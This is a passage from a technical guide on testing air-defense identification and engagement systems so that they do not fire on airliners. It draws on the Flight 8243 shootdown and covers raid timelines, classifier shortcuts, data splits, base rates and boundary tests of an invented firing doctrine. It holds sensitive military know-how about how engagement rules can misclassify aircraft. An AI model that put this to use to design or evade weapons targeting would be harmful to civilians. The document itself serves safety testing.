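On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 from Baku with 67 people on board reached the Grozny area, in the Russian republic of Chechnya, while Russian forces were defending it against Ukrainian drones. Air-defense fire crippled the aircraft. The pilots flew across the Caspian Sea to Aktau in Kazakhstan, where the aircraft crashed near the airport, killing 38 people.

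The fullest record is Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport's *Предварительный отчет по результатам расследования авиационного происшествия*, the preliminary report of February 2025. Its times are in UTC, three hours behind Grozny:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:26 | The crew reports that both GPS receivers have lost their signal |
| 04:53 | The crew breaks off the first approach to Grozny |
| 05:01 | The controller loses sight of the aircraft on the display, for about three minutes |
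| 05:09:58 | The tower clears the second approach to land |
| 05:11:42 | The crew decides to return to Baku |
| 05:13:31 | First impact |
| 05:13:56 | Second impact; all three hydraulic systems have already lost pressure |
| 05:21:42 | A coordinator in Rostov tells Grozny by phone that its airspace is closed |
| 06:28 | The aircraft crashes near Aktau |

Before the first impact, the flight had been under the Grozny tower's control for almost 37 minutes, more than twice the average stay in the example sector. A battery's radar would have shown an aircraft that descended toward the airport, climbed away, circled and then came back for a second attempt to land. These maneuvers were normal for an airliner in bad weather without satellite navigation.

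At the first impact, the airliner was climbing at 19 meters a second through about 1,070 meters. Its speed was 417 km/h, more than twice that of a drone flying at 180 km/h. It was heading northwest, away from Grozny, which lies south of the airport. Solid cloud began 240 meters above the ground, so a camera on the ground probably could not have shown what the aircraft was. Raid scenarios should therefore include low cloud.

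The altitude data were ambiguous too. On the second approach, the controller's data showed the aircraft at 330 meters while the pilots reported 500. The difference is close to the airport's elevation of 164 meters, so one figure may have been height above the runway and the other height above sea level. Software that compared them directly could have treated the altitude of a normally functioning airliner as false.

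#### When the airspace closed

Russian air-defense authorities can issue an order called "Kover" (Carpet), which requires all aircraft except military and rescue flights to land or leave at once, according to FlightGlobal. The Rostov coordinator told neighboring control centers that a Carpet order for Grozny applied from "minute 15", with a radius of 50, presumably kilometers. Controllers in these recordings give other times as minutes past the hour, so the phrase probably means 05:15, a minute and a half after the first impact. Orda's *AZAL Plane Crash*, a partial English translation, once translates it as "in 15 minutes", which would put the closure even later. The call to Grozny came eight minutes after the first impact, although an earlier exchange suggests that the order was already on a screen.

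Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, complained that Russia closed the airspace only after firing on the aircraft, according to Global Voices' *‘Foreign metal objects’ led to the crash of Azerbaijan Airlines flight* (2025). The head of Russia's aviation regulator blamed the failed landings on the weather and the Carpet order, but the director of Grozny airport said the flight had left before the order took effect, RBC-Ukraine (2024) reported. The recordings fit the accounts of Aliyev and the airport director, because the tower was still clearing the flight to land less than four minutes before the first impact.

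#### What hit the aircraft, and why

In *Промежуточное сообщение о ходе расследования авиационного происшествия* (2025), an interim statement from Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport, investigators concluded that warhead fragments had presumably caused the damage to the aircraft. They had taken a large number of metal objects out of holes in the tail, but found no traces of explosive and could not establish where the fragments came from. Their final report was still to come. The pilots thought they had hit birds, and the Kremlin's first response also blamed birds.

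The Russian and Azerbaijani foreign ministries have since jointly attributed the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system" in Russian airspace and announced an agreement on compensation (Azerbaijan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026).

How it happened is still disputed. According to the Kremlin (2025), Vladimir Putin told Aliyev that Russia had been tracking three Ukrainian drones that night, that its air defense had malfunctioned, and that two missiles had exploded about ten meters from the aircraft, possibly by self-destructing. In the transcript from the President of Azerbaijan, Putin also says that warhead fragments were not the main cause of the damage, which conflicts with the Kazakh finding. The self-destruction theory is hard to believe because it would require two missiles to destroy themselves beside the same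 airliner 25 seconds apart. A proximity fuze, which sets off a warhead near its target, would produce that result.

Azerbaijani officials suspected a Pantsir, a short-range Russian system, according to Airways. The official statements don't explain what the operators saw, whether the system was in an automatic mode or whether anyone had told the battery about the flight. "Unintended operation" could mean that the equipment fired by itself or that a crew deliberately fired at the wrong aircraft. A tester should cover both possibilities by running the raid in automatic mode, to check whether the engagement doctrine excludes the airliner, and again with a crew approving each launch, to record which evidence the crew looked at.

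### Airline warnings during the 2026 war

Airlines can avoid a war zone if they have enough warning. On 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel began their war with Iran, EASA's *Airspace of the Middle East and Persian Gulf* (2026) covered every altitude over 11 states, from Lebanon to Oman. According to Airways (2026), the bulletin's March version still advised airlines to avoid all altitudes, with a limited exception. EASA had reached revision 13 by 24 June.

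After ceasefires, EASA let the bulletin lapse on 8 July and kept separate warnings for Iran, Iraq and Lebanon (EASA, *Revised conflict zone advisories for Middle East*, 2026). Six days later it issued a new one, telling airlines to stay out of Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and part of the airspace over the Gulf of Oman (CAPA, *EASA issues new conflict zone bulletin for Persian Gulf and Gulf of Oman*, 2026).

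These warnings reduce traffic but do not stop it. The first bulletin came out on the day the war started, so it could do little for aircraft already in the air. A bulletin is only a recommendation, and an airline may still fly if its own risk assessment supports the flight, as GDN Online notes. EASA's *Airspace of Iran* (2026) applies to European airlines and to foreign ones flying under a European authorization, so it does not cover many local flights.

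Bulletins also don't record what happened in the air. A tester needs flight-tracking recordings and the states' own radar data from that day to find out how long controllers took to clear the Gulf's airspace, or how close any airliner came to a missile. The flight-tracking recordings may have gaps where interference removed aircraft positions.

The changes in July suggest that testers should run the raid with traffic that has just returned, as well as with full traffic and thin wartime traffic. Airlines may resume flights within days of a ceasefire, while a battery still has its wartime rules loaded.

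### Timing in the example sector

An airliner at 800 km/h takes 15 minutes to cross the 200 km sector, so airliners may need up to 15 minutes to leave after a closure order. Light aircraft can also land or leave within 15 minutes if their pilots hear the order. Even a plane halfway between the airport and the sector's edge is 50 km from both and can reach either in 12 minutes at 250 km/h. A light aircraft without a radio may stay in the sector for an hour.

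A cruise missile flying at 800 km/h and detected 100 km from the airport arrives in 7.5 minutes, while a drone flying at 180 km/h takes about 33 minutes. A missile raid therefore always overlaps with civil flights unless controllers close the sector before anyone detects the missiles. In a drone raid, a prompt closure order can prevent the overlap.

How promptly depends on where the battery starts shooting. If it opens fire at 30 km, the sector should be empty by the time the attackers reach that distance:

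latest closure order = time for the attacker to reach 30 km − 15 minutes

Detection range matters as well. The Earth's curvature hides low aircraft from ground radars, and the farthest distance at which a radar can see one is roughly:

range in km ≈ 4.1 × (√aircraft height + √antenna height), with heights in meters

A radar with its antenna 10 meters up can detect a missile or drone flying at 100 meters from at most about 54 km away. Detecting it at 100 km requires an outside source, such as a radar aircraft.

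| Attacker | Detected at | Reaches 30 km after | Reaches the airport after | Latest closure order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile | 100 km | 5 min | 7.5 min | 10 min before detection |
| Cruise missile | 54 km | 2 min | 4 min | 13 min before detection |
| Drone | 100 km | 23 min | 33 min | 8 min after detection |
| Drone | 54 km | 8 min | 18 min | 7 min before detection |

So even slow drones will meet civil traffic if the battery has only its own radar to warn it.

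If no aircraft enter the sector after the order and the 15 already inside continue as planned, the sector empties at about one aircraft a minute. If the order comes at the moment of detection, seven or eight civil aircraft would still be inside when the missile reaches the airport.

### A raid scenario as a timeline

In this scenario, four cruise missiles and 12 drones cross the 100 km line together, so a single warning precedes two waves. Minute 0 is when the first warning arrives from an outside radar.

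| Minute | Phase | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| −60 to 0 | Ordinary traffic | About 15 civil aircraft inside; the crew settles into a routine |
| 0 | First warning | The battery receives 16 new tracks from the east |
| 1 | Jamming | The defender disrupts satellite navigation; several airliners lose their ADS-B positions |
| 2 | Closure order | Controllers stop departures and turn back flights at the edge |
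| 2 to 17 | Diversions | Airliners land, leave or turn around; one breaks off its landing and climbs steeply |
| 5 to 8 | Raid | The crew switches to automatic engagement; the missiles come within range with about 12 civil aircraft inside, and nine or ten remain at the end |
| 18 | Late arrivals | Two airliners too short of fuel to go elsewhere enter from the west |
| 23 to 33 | Second wave | The drones come within range as the two airliners approach, due to land at about minute 34 |
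| 45 to 75 | Reopening | About ten of the 15 arrivals that the closure kept out come in within 15 minutes, twice the usual rate |

The late arrivals are the hardest aircraft to identify in this scenario. The crew has just fought off missiles and knows the sector is closed when two tracks with unreliable ADS-B positions descend toward the airport. Both aircraft still reply to Mode 3 interrogations, so the system can label them neutral if it keeps checking.

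A closure order can mislead a crew. If the crew hears "airspace closed" at minute 2 and takes it to mean "airspace empty", it may treat the 12 airliners still on their way out as attackers, much as the Gettysburg's crew mistook its returning jets for attackers. A system's rules can contain the same error, for example if they stop protecting civil corridors as soon as someone marks them closed. The tester should check that a closure alone never changes an aircraft's label.

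The people playing the civil control center should decide which flights land, leave or hold, because it would be equally unrealistic to script every airliner to turn around at the same second or to script none to turn around.

#### Variables to change

| Variable | Values to try | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closure order | 10 minutes before the warning; 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20 minutes after; after the first launch | The last value matches the likely sequence at Grozny |
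| Battery hears of the closure | With the controllers; 7 minutes later; never | Messages may be slow or lost |
| Reopening | Minute 12 or minute 45 | At minute 12 the missiles are gone but the drones are 64 km away |
| Raid size | 0, 16, 32 and 64 objects | Finds the load at which identification suffers |
| Raid direction | From the side that airliners land from, or the opposite side | Airliners and attackers share the same part of the screen |
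| Jamming | None; from minute 1; from 47 minutes before the raid | Flight 8243 had no GPS for 47 minutes before the first impact |
| Engagement mode | Semi-automatic; automatic during the raid; automatic until the end | Shows whether a forgotten switch endangers returning flights |
| Civil traffic | 2 aircraft, 15 aircraft, or a rush after reopening | Covers a quiet night, a busy day and a ceasefire |

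As with the transponder faults, testers should change one variable at a time before changing several together. They also need to report the attackers that got through.

### Signs that the system is skipping identification checks

When there are many tracks to process, an air-defense system or its crew may skip identification checks to keep up. Commanders may choose to accept this in a heavy attack, but it becomes dangerous when the crew doesn't know it is happening.

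The tester should list the checks that apply to a civil aircraft, such as matching its Mode 3 code with a flight plan, comparing its ADS-B and radar positions, checking its route, interrogating it again just before launch and calling it by radio. For every track, the system should log each check as passed, failed or not carried out, with the time. A log of launches won't reveal skipped checks, since an unchecked airliner may survive by luck.

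The same 15 airliners should fly the same paths in every run while the number of attackers rises. Twenty runs at each level give 300 civil tracks. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Raid objects | Checks completed per airliner, of 5 | Seconds between interrogations | Median time to accept a recommendation | Airliners declared hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5 | No recommendations | 0 of 300 |
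| 16 | 4.8 | 5 | 9 seconds | 0 of 300 |
| 32 | 3.1 | 12 | 3 seconds | 0 of 300 |
| 64 | 1.9 | 20 | 1 second | 9 of 300 |

There are no false-hostile errors up to 32 objects, but the other three columns have already worsened by then. An operator who accepts a recommendation in one second has probably not read the evidence for it. Even with zero errors in 300 tracks, the true error rate could still be close to 1%. The safe limit in this example is therefore somewhere between 16 and 32 objects, and a tester who looked only at false-hostile errors would have set it too high.

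Another useful measure is the share of labels set by a default rule, such as "unknown after 60 seconds without a reply", instead of by a completed check. The age of friendly positions on the data link is also useful, because it grows when the network has too many messages to send.

The order in which checks are dropped also matters. Dropping the radio call first saves the most time and loses little, since many pilots would not hear it. The flight-plan match is worth keeping longer because it provides some of the best evidence about an airliner whose satellite navigation has failed.

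A crew may skip checks because it has too many tracks to handle. It may also skip them when it has plenty of time, because it expects an attack. Two extra runs separate these causes. In the first, the crew receives a warning of a raid that never comes. In the second, it receives no warning, but the screen shows 40 additional harmless aircraft. If the crew skips checks only in the first run, the cause is its expectations, and faster software won't help. If it skips them only in the second, the cause is workload, which better automation might reduce.

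Finally, the tester should measure how long the system and its operators take to return to normal operation after the raid. The raid in the timeline ends at minute 33, and the airliners return at minute 45. If the system still skips checks then, or nobody has switched off automatic engagement, the airliners will be subject to rules meant for the raid.

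## Training and test data for machine-learned track classifiers

Engineers write most identification rules by hand, such as a rule that drops a civil label after 60 seconds without a reply. A machine-learned classifier instead derives its rules from thousands of example tracks. Testers cannot simply read those rules from the finished program, so they have to check carefully which tracks the developers trained it on and whether the test tracks were new to it.

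### From a track to probabilities

*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) describes a typical classifier for combat aircraft. The software cuts a 20-second track into one-second pieces and computes statistics for each, such as the average speed and the spread of the turn rate. Three models then estimate how likely the object is to belong to each of eight classes, from airliner to air-to-air missile. The software merges the three estimates, then combines the result with those from earlier seconds, so it can give an early answer and refine it as the track continues.

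Neural networks usually produce a raw score for each class and convert the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

probability of a class = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

Suppose a network has three classes and scores a party balloon 3 for "drone", 1 for "airliner" and 0 for "missile". Softmax turns these scores into 84%, 11% and 4%. Scores of −7, −9 and −10 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The crew would therefore see "drone, 84%" even if the balloon resembled none of the three classes.

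### Many airliners, few fighters, almost no attacks

Anyone with a receiver can record civil traffic. *FlowATC* (2026) collected broadcasts within 60 nautical miles (111 km) of San Francisco Bay. Of the individual aircraft, 41.8% were large airliners, 32.1% were light aircraft, and 10.8% were heavy jets such as the Boeing 747.

Military aircraft are much scarcer than civilian ones. The 921 fighters in the Classi-Fly data from Strohmeier and colleagues were about 1% of the 87,000 aircraft the researchers started with. They wanted 1,000 aircraft in each of eight categories but found only 402 tankers that had suitable transponders and that they could identify reliably. Nearly half of the aircraft they selected were American.

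Recordings of real attacks are almost never public, so developers simulate them. Bhutia and colleagues found no public data set and generated 500 tracks for each class. They note that earlier military studies also built private data sets, with different features and labels, so the published accuracy figures are not meaningfully comparable.

Recorded tracks can also have wrong labels. *Helicopter Track Identification with Autoencoder* (2021), from the US research organization MITRE, reports that many tracks have a missing or mistaken aircraft type. If developers take the label from an aircraft's broadcast identity and also give the classifier that identity as an input, the classifier can score well by copying the label from the input. It will then fail when an aircraft's transponder stops transmitting.

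### Learning to tell recordings from simulations

If the benign examples are recorded and the hostile ones are simulated, a classifier can succeed without learning anything about hostility. It may instead identify the simulated tracks by their smoothness, a problem that also arises in scenarios that mix replayed and generated traffic. A model that learns to treat smooth tracks as hostile will score very well in testing. In service, it may classify a real missile as benign because real radars produce jittery tracks, and an airliner as hostile when a more precise radar tracks it smoothly.

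A classifier trained on simulated tracks of one class and recorded tracks of another may learn to tell simulation from recording. Tsakirakis's (2022) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Classification of Birds and Drones Exploiting Kinematic Properties for Surveillance Radars*, compared 250 simulated drone flights with 250 segments of one pigeon's recorded flight. Two standard classifiers, trained on a random 80% of the tracks, labeled the other 20% with 100% accuracy using only average acceleration. Tsakirakis attributed this to the drones' sharp maneuvers and the pigeon's straight course. That is plausible, but the drones maneuvered sharply because the simulation flew them between random waypoints. The drone tracks also lasted 34 seconds and the pigeon tracks 30, so a classifier using only duration would have been 100% accurate too.

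Tsakirakis cautioned that acceleration still needed checking on real tracks. The available radar data had no labels apart from some known drone flights, so software grouped the tracks by heading and curvature into 2,609 "drones" and 749 "birds", and most of those labels could not be checked.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains why ordinary training favors shortcuts. Once a model fits most examples with an easy cue, its error on them is close to zero, so it has little incentive to learn more meaningful features. It can then fail badly after even a small change in the data. Very few examples containing the cue may be enough to cause this. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), researchers planted actors' names that matched good or bad reviews in a text classifier's training data. With names in 1% of the examples, the classifier got every review wrong when the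 name was one it had learned to associate with the opposite rating. Radar tracks may behave differently from text, but a developer shouldn't assume that a small batch of odd tracks is harmless.

The easiest way to check whether a track classifier relies on a shortcut is to train a second classifier on only incidental features of the data, such as track length, update interval, number of decimal places and share of missing values. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) used this approach to audit a fake-news data set. If the second classifier can separate benign from hostile tracks, the data need repair before anyone trusts the main result.

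Automatic methods can also detect shortcuts. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) planted a shortcut in one class of each of 24 data sets. Its method found the affected class in 19 of them and raised no false alarms on the clean versions, so an alarm is better evidence of a shortcut than the lack of an alarm is of clean data.

The most direct check is to fill in the missing kind of example:

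| | Recorded | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Plentiful | Easy to make, but often left out |
| Hostile | Almost none, apart from target drones at test ranges | Plentiful |

The tester runs 1,000 recorded airliner paths through the simulator that produced the hostile tracks. If the classifier labels 400 of the simulated copies hostile but only one of the original recordings, it has learned to associate the simulator's output with hostile aircraft.

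Conditions in the data can also act as shortcuts. If every simulated raid includes satellite-navigation interference and every recorded airliner flew in peacetime, the classifier may learn to treat interference as a sign of attack. Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243, which had lost GPS, would have matched that pattern.

### What classifiers manage on aircraft tracks

Strohmeier and colleagues described each aircraft by 12 features, including flight duration, altitude and acceleration, pooled over all of its flights. They held back a fifth of the aircraft for testing. Their best method labeled 86.7% of these correctly, but they had excluded every aircraft with fewer than 30 flights. In a separate trial with no minimum, accuracy was 61%. The lower figure is more relevant to air defense, where a system may see only a few minutes of a single flight, and even that is probably too high.

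The 30-flight minimum also reduced the number of fighters. They had 6,918 flights in total, so at most 230 fighters could have met it. Among the remaining aircraft, the classifiers often confused military transports with business jets, an error that mixes up military and civil aircraft.

The same researchers then tested the classifier on 1,066 aircraft missing from public databases. They withheld a label when no class reached a confidence score of 0.5, which left 48% unclassified. Of the 316 aircraft that the classifier labeled as airliners, 305 were airliners and 11 were large business jets. Withholding a label is useful in air defense, where "unknown" is often the correct answer.

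Radar tracks without transponder data are harder to classify. *A recursive kinematic random forest and alpha beta filter classifier* tested a classifier on tracks from a radar that measured neither height nor speed directly. The classifier was correct on 82.6% of simulated data and 79.7% of real data. The small drop shows that simulation can predict real performance reasonably well, at least for one radar and one set of classes.

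#### A military example

Bhutia and colleagues report 88% accuracy for their eight classes. The classifier mixed up bombers and airliners in particular, and the limits that the researchers set for the simulated tracks show why:

| Class | Speed | Maximum altitude | Turn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber | 75–105 m/s | 50,000 ft | 0.05–0.2 rad/s |
| Airliner | 75–105 m/s | 45,000 ft | 0.05–0.2 rad/s |
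| Multi-role fighter | 50–390 m/s | 50,000 ft | 0.05–0.4 rad/s |
| Air-to-air missile | 200–500 m/s | 100,000 ft | 0.3–0.4 rad/s |

A real airliner cruises at about 800 km/h (222 m/s), more than twice the speed of the fastest airliner in the table. At that speed and 35,000 feet, it falls within the limits of only the fighter and missile classes. The study did not test recorded airliner tracks, so it is unknown how the classifier would label one, and testers should check this first.

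Because the software confused bombers with airliners, the researchers let it answer "bomber or airliner". This reflects the software's uncertainty and is much better than a confident guess. But their scoring counts that answer as correct for either aircraft, so an air-defense tester has to score it separately as "unknown".

Their software also predicts intent, with 93% accuracy. An airliner that points toward the observer and closes in counts as "suspicious", so every flight arriving at a defended airport would qualify. The accuracy figure is also partly circular, because the researchers labeled a track as attacking by applying three geometric rules, then gave the classifier the share of time the track satisfied those same rules.

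### Objects that the training data left out

No training set covers everything that flies. The one Strohmeier and colleagues used, for example, had no drones, gliders or ultralights. A classifier should label an unfamiliar object "unknown", but a softmax classifier can't do so unless developers add a way to reject an input.

In *Zero-Bias Deep Learning for Accurate Identification of Internet of Things (IoT) Devices*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a network to recognize 30 aircraft by small quirks in their transponders' radio signals, then tested it on signals from 120 others. An ordinary network's raw scores for known and unknown aircraft overlapped so much that no cutoff separated them well. When the researchers changed the last layer to measure only how closely a signal's pattern matched each known one, the two groups separated much better.

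A cutoff that rejects unfamiliar objects also rejects some familiar aircraft. The study's cutoff is one standard deviation below the median score of known aircraft. If those scores follow a bell curve, it rejects about 16% of familiar aircraft, which in the example sector would turn about 230 of the 1,440 daily flights into unknowns. A test report should give the share of familiar aircraft rejected alongside the share of unfamiliar objects rejected.

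Testers can create an unfamiliar class by having developers leave one out of training. Developers might withhold all gliders, for example, and testers would then count how many gliders the trained classifier labels "unknown", "light aircraft" or "hostile". Repeating this with balloons and survey aircraft shows whether the classifier labels unfamiliar aircraft "unknown" in general or only does so for gliders.

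### Why 99.9% can become 18%

Suppose a classifier catches 99% of hostile tracks and mislabels 0.1% of non-hostile tracks as hostile. In a balanced test with 1,000 tracks of each kind, it makes 990 correct hostile calls and one incorrect call, so 99.9% of its hostile calls are right.

With the 2003 figures from Iraq, nine missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties, the same classifier would catch about nine missiles and make 41 false calls. Only 18% of its hostile calls would be right. The general formula is:

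share of hostile calls that are right = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the hostile share of all tracks, d is the detection rate, and f is the false-hostile rate. The result would be 68% with 90 missiles and 96% with 900.

The classifier's own probabilities need the same correction if its developers trained it on balanced data. This is easiest with odds, meaning the probability of "hostile" divided by the probability of "benign":

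corrected odds = classifier's odds × (hostile-to-benign ratio in real traffic ÷ the same ratio in training)

A classifier output of 99.9% hostile means odds of 999 to 1. Correcting for the 2003 ratio of one missile to 4,556 sorties reduces the odds to 999 ÷ 4,556, or 0.22, which is a probability of 18%. The crew would need an output of about 99.998% to be 90% sure after the correction. Few classifiers produce probabilities reliable to that many digits.

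The correction assumes that hostile and benign tracks each look the same in service as in training, and that someone knows the real ratio of hostile to benign tracks. Nobody knows that ratio before a war, so a tester should report results for several ratios. The correction amounts to moving the threshold for calling a track hostile, so it can't improve the classifier's ability to tell the two kinds apart.

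*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* recommends separating the effect of a changed proportion of hostile to benign tracks from a real loss of discrimination. Suppose 99.9% of a classifier's hostile calls were right in testing but only 10% were right in the field. The changed proportion alone would lower the figure to 18%. If the detection rate held, the further drop to 10% means that the false-hostile rate doubled to about 0.2%, and the developers should look for what changed in the benign traffic.

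As with transponder failure rates, the unit of a false-hostile rate matters, and the figures above require a rate per flight. A classifier like the one by Bhutia and colleagues gives a new answer every second, so it gives 900 answers during a 15-minute flight. If 0.1% of those answers were false-hostile and the errors were independent, 59% of airliners would be called hostile at least once. Real errors cluster, which lowers that share.

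### Keeping near-copies out of the test

Developers often cut tracks into short pieces and randomly assign 80% to training and 20% to testing. With one-second pieces, 96% of the test pieces would have an immediate neighbor in the training data, so the classifier could do well by memorizing each flight.

Brooks (2018), in *Using Autoencoders To Learn Interesting Features For Detecting Surveillance Aircraft*, trained a network on 9,017 one-hour sequences from 41 aircraft over nine days, with 20% set aside for validation. Even if all 41 had flown around the clock, they would have logged only 8,856 hours, so some sequences must overlap or come from short flights padded with zeros. The features the network kept included latitude, longitude and time, so a classifier built on them could learn where those 41 aircraft flew during the nine days. Testers can check for this by moving a flight to another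 region and seeing whether its label changes.

Some researchers take more care to keep their data sets separate. *On the Generalization Properties of Deep Learning for Aircraft Fuel Flow Estimation* (2024) kept every flight in its second data set out of the first. This prevents exact copies, but the second set could still include the same aircraft flying the same route a day later. *ASCENT* (2026) used recordings from two Pennsylvania airports that had no official split. It divided each airport's files by their order, putting the middle half in one group and the first and last quarters in the other. If the files are in date order, few near-copies are split between the groups, but the groups still share an airport and probably many local aircraft.

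An air-defense test needs stricter separation:

| Split by | What crosses over in a random split | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | One aircraft's habits, equipment and regular routes | Keep all flights of an aircraft on one side |
| Date | The same storm, runway direction or interference | Withhold whole weeks, later than the training data |
| Airport | The local routes and terrain | Withhold at least one airport |
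| Sensor | A radar's update rate, noise and alignment error | Withhold one radar; keep two radars' views of one flight together |
| Simulator | The motion model's smoothness and limits | Test on tracks from a different simulator |

If each airport has its own radar, withholding an airport from the training data also withholds its radar, and the tester can't tell whether the new airport or the new radar caused a failure. Moving one radar between two airports lets the tester separate the two effects.

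Combining the rules means discarding many flights. Suppose there are a million flights spread evenly over five airports, 12 months and ten groups of aircraft. Withholding one of each leaves 660,000 flights for training and only 1,667 that are new in all three respects. The tester has to discard the other 338,000 because they share an airport, a month or an aircraft group with the test flights. Airliner data are plentiful enough for this, but military tracks are scarce, so for them it is more practical to run separate tests that each withhold only an airport, a month or an aircraft group.

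Developers should split the data into training and test sets before they clean it, scale the features or generate extra tracks. Otherwise, information from the test flights leaks into training.

#### Saving the rare flights

At one emergency code per 13,000 flights, the example sector has about 40 emergencies a year. A random split would put 32 in the training set and eight in the test set. A classifier that declared one in five emergencies hostile would have a 17% chance of declaring none of those eight hostile, so the test could easily miss a serious fault.

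It is better to reserve all 40 for testing and train on ordinary flights edited to resemble emergencies. The nearby airliners that controllers turned out of the way belong in the test set too, because the same event affected their tracks. Testers should withhold half of the reserved flights until the final test, because flights no longer count as new once developers have seen which emergencies their classifier failed on and have retrained it.

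### The case for synthetic tracks

Without simulation, a classifier would have almost no attacks to learn from. Simulation also lets developers vary one thing at a time and produce combinations that no one has recorded. For benign traffic, *Aircraft Trajectory Dataset Augmentation in Latent Space* (2025) adds generated paths to a set of 7,712 recorded arrivals at Incheon airport. Developers who do this have to train the generator only on the training flights, because one that has learned from the test flights can produce near-copies of them.

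Synthetic attackers reflect what their designers believe about attackers. The airliners limited to 105 m/s show how wrong such limits can be, even for an aircraft whose true speed anyone can look up. Errors about an enemy missile would be much harder to notice. When the same generator produces the training and test data, a high test score mostly shows that the classifier has learned the generator's limits.

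A sensible compromise is to train on a mix of recorded and synthetic benign tracks but test benign performance only on recorded flights. Developers can raise the synthetic share of the benign training data in steps, for example to 10%, 50% and 90%, and measure the false-hostile rate on the recorded flights at each step. If the rate stops falling or starts to rise, more synthetic data won't help.

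The hostile class also needs real tracks, even if only a few. Target drones at a test range and friendly jets flying missile-like profiles can supply some. The jet tracks are especially useful because they are benign but resemble attacks, as the Tornado's did in 2003. If the classifier labels them all hostile, it has a fault that a large set of recorded airliner tracks would not have revealed.

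## Testing automated engagement rules on harmless edge cases

A wrong label becomes dangerous when the engagement doctrine acts on it. The doctrine's rules set conditions on speed, height, heading, origin, identity and range. Armed forces keep their real doctrines secret, but a short invented one is enough to show how an ordinary flight can meet every condition for firing and how testers can look for such flights.

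### Four rules and one late airliner

Suppose the battery at the example sector's airport applies these rules and recalculates every label every few seconds:

1. **Identity.** A valid Mode 5 reply in the last 60 seconds makes a track friendly. A Mode 3 reply that matches a flight plan makes it neutral.
2. **Route.** A track without such a reply is still neutral if it is within 5 km of a civil corridor's center line and within 15 minutes of a scheduled arrival there.
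3. **Classification.** Any other track is hostile if it came from the east, flies faster than 120 meters a second, is below 4,000 meters and points within 10 degrees of the battery. Otherwise it is unknown.
4. **Shot.** In automatic mode the battery fires at a hostile track within 40 km. In semi-automatic mode it recommends firing.

An airliner from the east is due at 02:00, with no other arrival due within an hour of that time. It is 27 minutes late, its transponder is silent, and it is flying parallel to the corridor, 6 km north of the center line, to avoid a storm. It descends on a normal 3-degree path at 140 meters a second.

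It drops below 4,000 meters about 76 km out, and the battery labels it hostile. Some four minutes later, at 40 km, the battery fires. The table changes one thing about the flight at a time:

| Change | Label at 40 km | Shot |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hostile | Yes |
| On time | Hostile | Yes |
| On the center line | Hostile | Yes |
| Transponder sends the assigned code | Neutral | No |
| 7 km off the center line instead of 6 | Unknown | No |
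| 110 meters a second instead of 140 | Unknown | No |

Of the flight's three oddities, only the transponder changes the result when corrected alone. Correcting only the delay leaves the airliner too far from the corridor, and moving it to the center line without correcting the delay leaves it late. Correcting both changes the result to neutral. An investigator who tested each correction only on its own would wrongly conclude that the delay and the storm had no effect.

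Oddly, the airliner in the 7 km row avoids engagement because it is farther off course. When an aircraft flies parallel to the corridor, the angle between its heading and the direction to the battery grows as it approaches. At 6 km off the line, that angle is 8.6 degrees when the airliner comes into range. At 7 km, it passes 10 degrees about 300 meters before the airliner comes into range.

The time of day matters too. At noon, with 21 arrivals an hour, an airliner on the center line would nearly always be within 15 minutes of some other flight's scheduled time, so rule 2 would protect it however late it was. The rule would also protect a cruise missile flying down the corridor.

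### Both sides of every limit

The rules contain seven limits: 60 seconds, 5 km, 15 minutes, 120 meters a second, 4,000 meters, 10 degrees and 40 km. For each, the tester flies a harmless track slightly inside the limit, exactly on it and slightly outside. The margin on either side has to be larger than the radar's measuring error. If the radar measures speed to within 3 meters a second, an airliner flying at 121 meters a second will flicker between "hostile" and "unknown", and the tester should also test how the software handles a label that changes every few seconds.

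To test one condition, the tester must vary it while all the others favor a shot. Rule 1 excludes an airliner with a working transponder, so flying at 119 or 121 meters a second doesn't change the result. Ordinary traffic rarely gets past rule 1, so a month of it can leave the other three rules untested.

Testing at coarse steps can miss a danger zone. Rule 2 protects a silent, on-time airliner within 5 km of the center line, and beyond 6.9 km the airliner no longer points at the battery when it comes into range. Between those distances, the system fires on it. A tester who tried 0, 4, 8 and 12 km would find four safe flights. Once the limits are written down, the tester can work out where two of them leave a gap and put a track there.

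Some boundary errors come from how programmers write the limits down. If one program stores the height limit as 4,000 meters and another as 13,000 feet, which is 3,962 meters, a track at 3,980 meters is below the limit in one and above it in the other.

Rule conditions without numbers, such as "came from the east," also have edge cases. An airliner from the west may circle east of the airport, drop off the radar for half a minute and return as a new track. Software that treats the place where a track was first detected as its origin will classify the airliner as coming from the east. A departing flight that turns back with a sick passenger raises the same problem.

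### Pairs and triples

The airliner was shot at only when its transponder was silent and at least one other condition was unusual, so testing unusual conditions one at a time would have missed the failure. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, at least with crews. A pairwise design is a compromise that uses a small set of runs to cover every pair of values from any two conditions at least once.

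Here are four conditions with three values each. They make 81 combinations, and nine runs cover every pair:

| Run | Transponder | Minutes late | Km off center | Speed (m/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replies | 0 | 0 | 110 | Neutral |
| 2 | Replies | 14 | 4 | 125 | Neutral |
| 3 | Replies | 27 | 6 | 140 | Neutral |
| 4 | Wrong code | 0 | 4 | 140 | Neutral |
| 5 | Wrong code | 14 | 6 | 110 | Unknown |
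| 6 | Wrong code | 27 | 0 | 125 | Shot |
| 7 | Silent | 0 | 6 | 125 | Shot |
| 8 | Silent | 14 | 0 | 140 | Neutral |
| 9 | Silent | 27 | 4 | 110 | Unknown |

Two of the nine runs end in a shot, compared with 20 of the full 81. The saving grows with the size of the problem:

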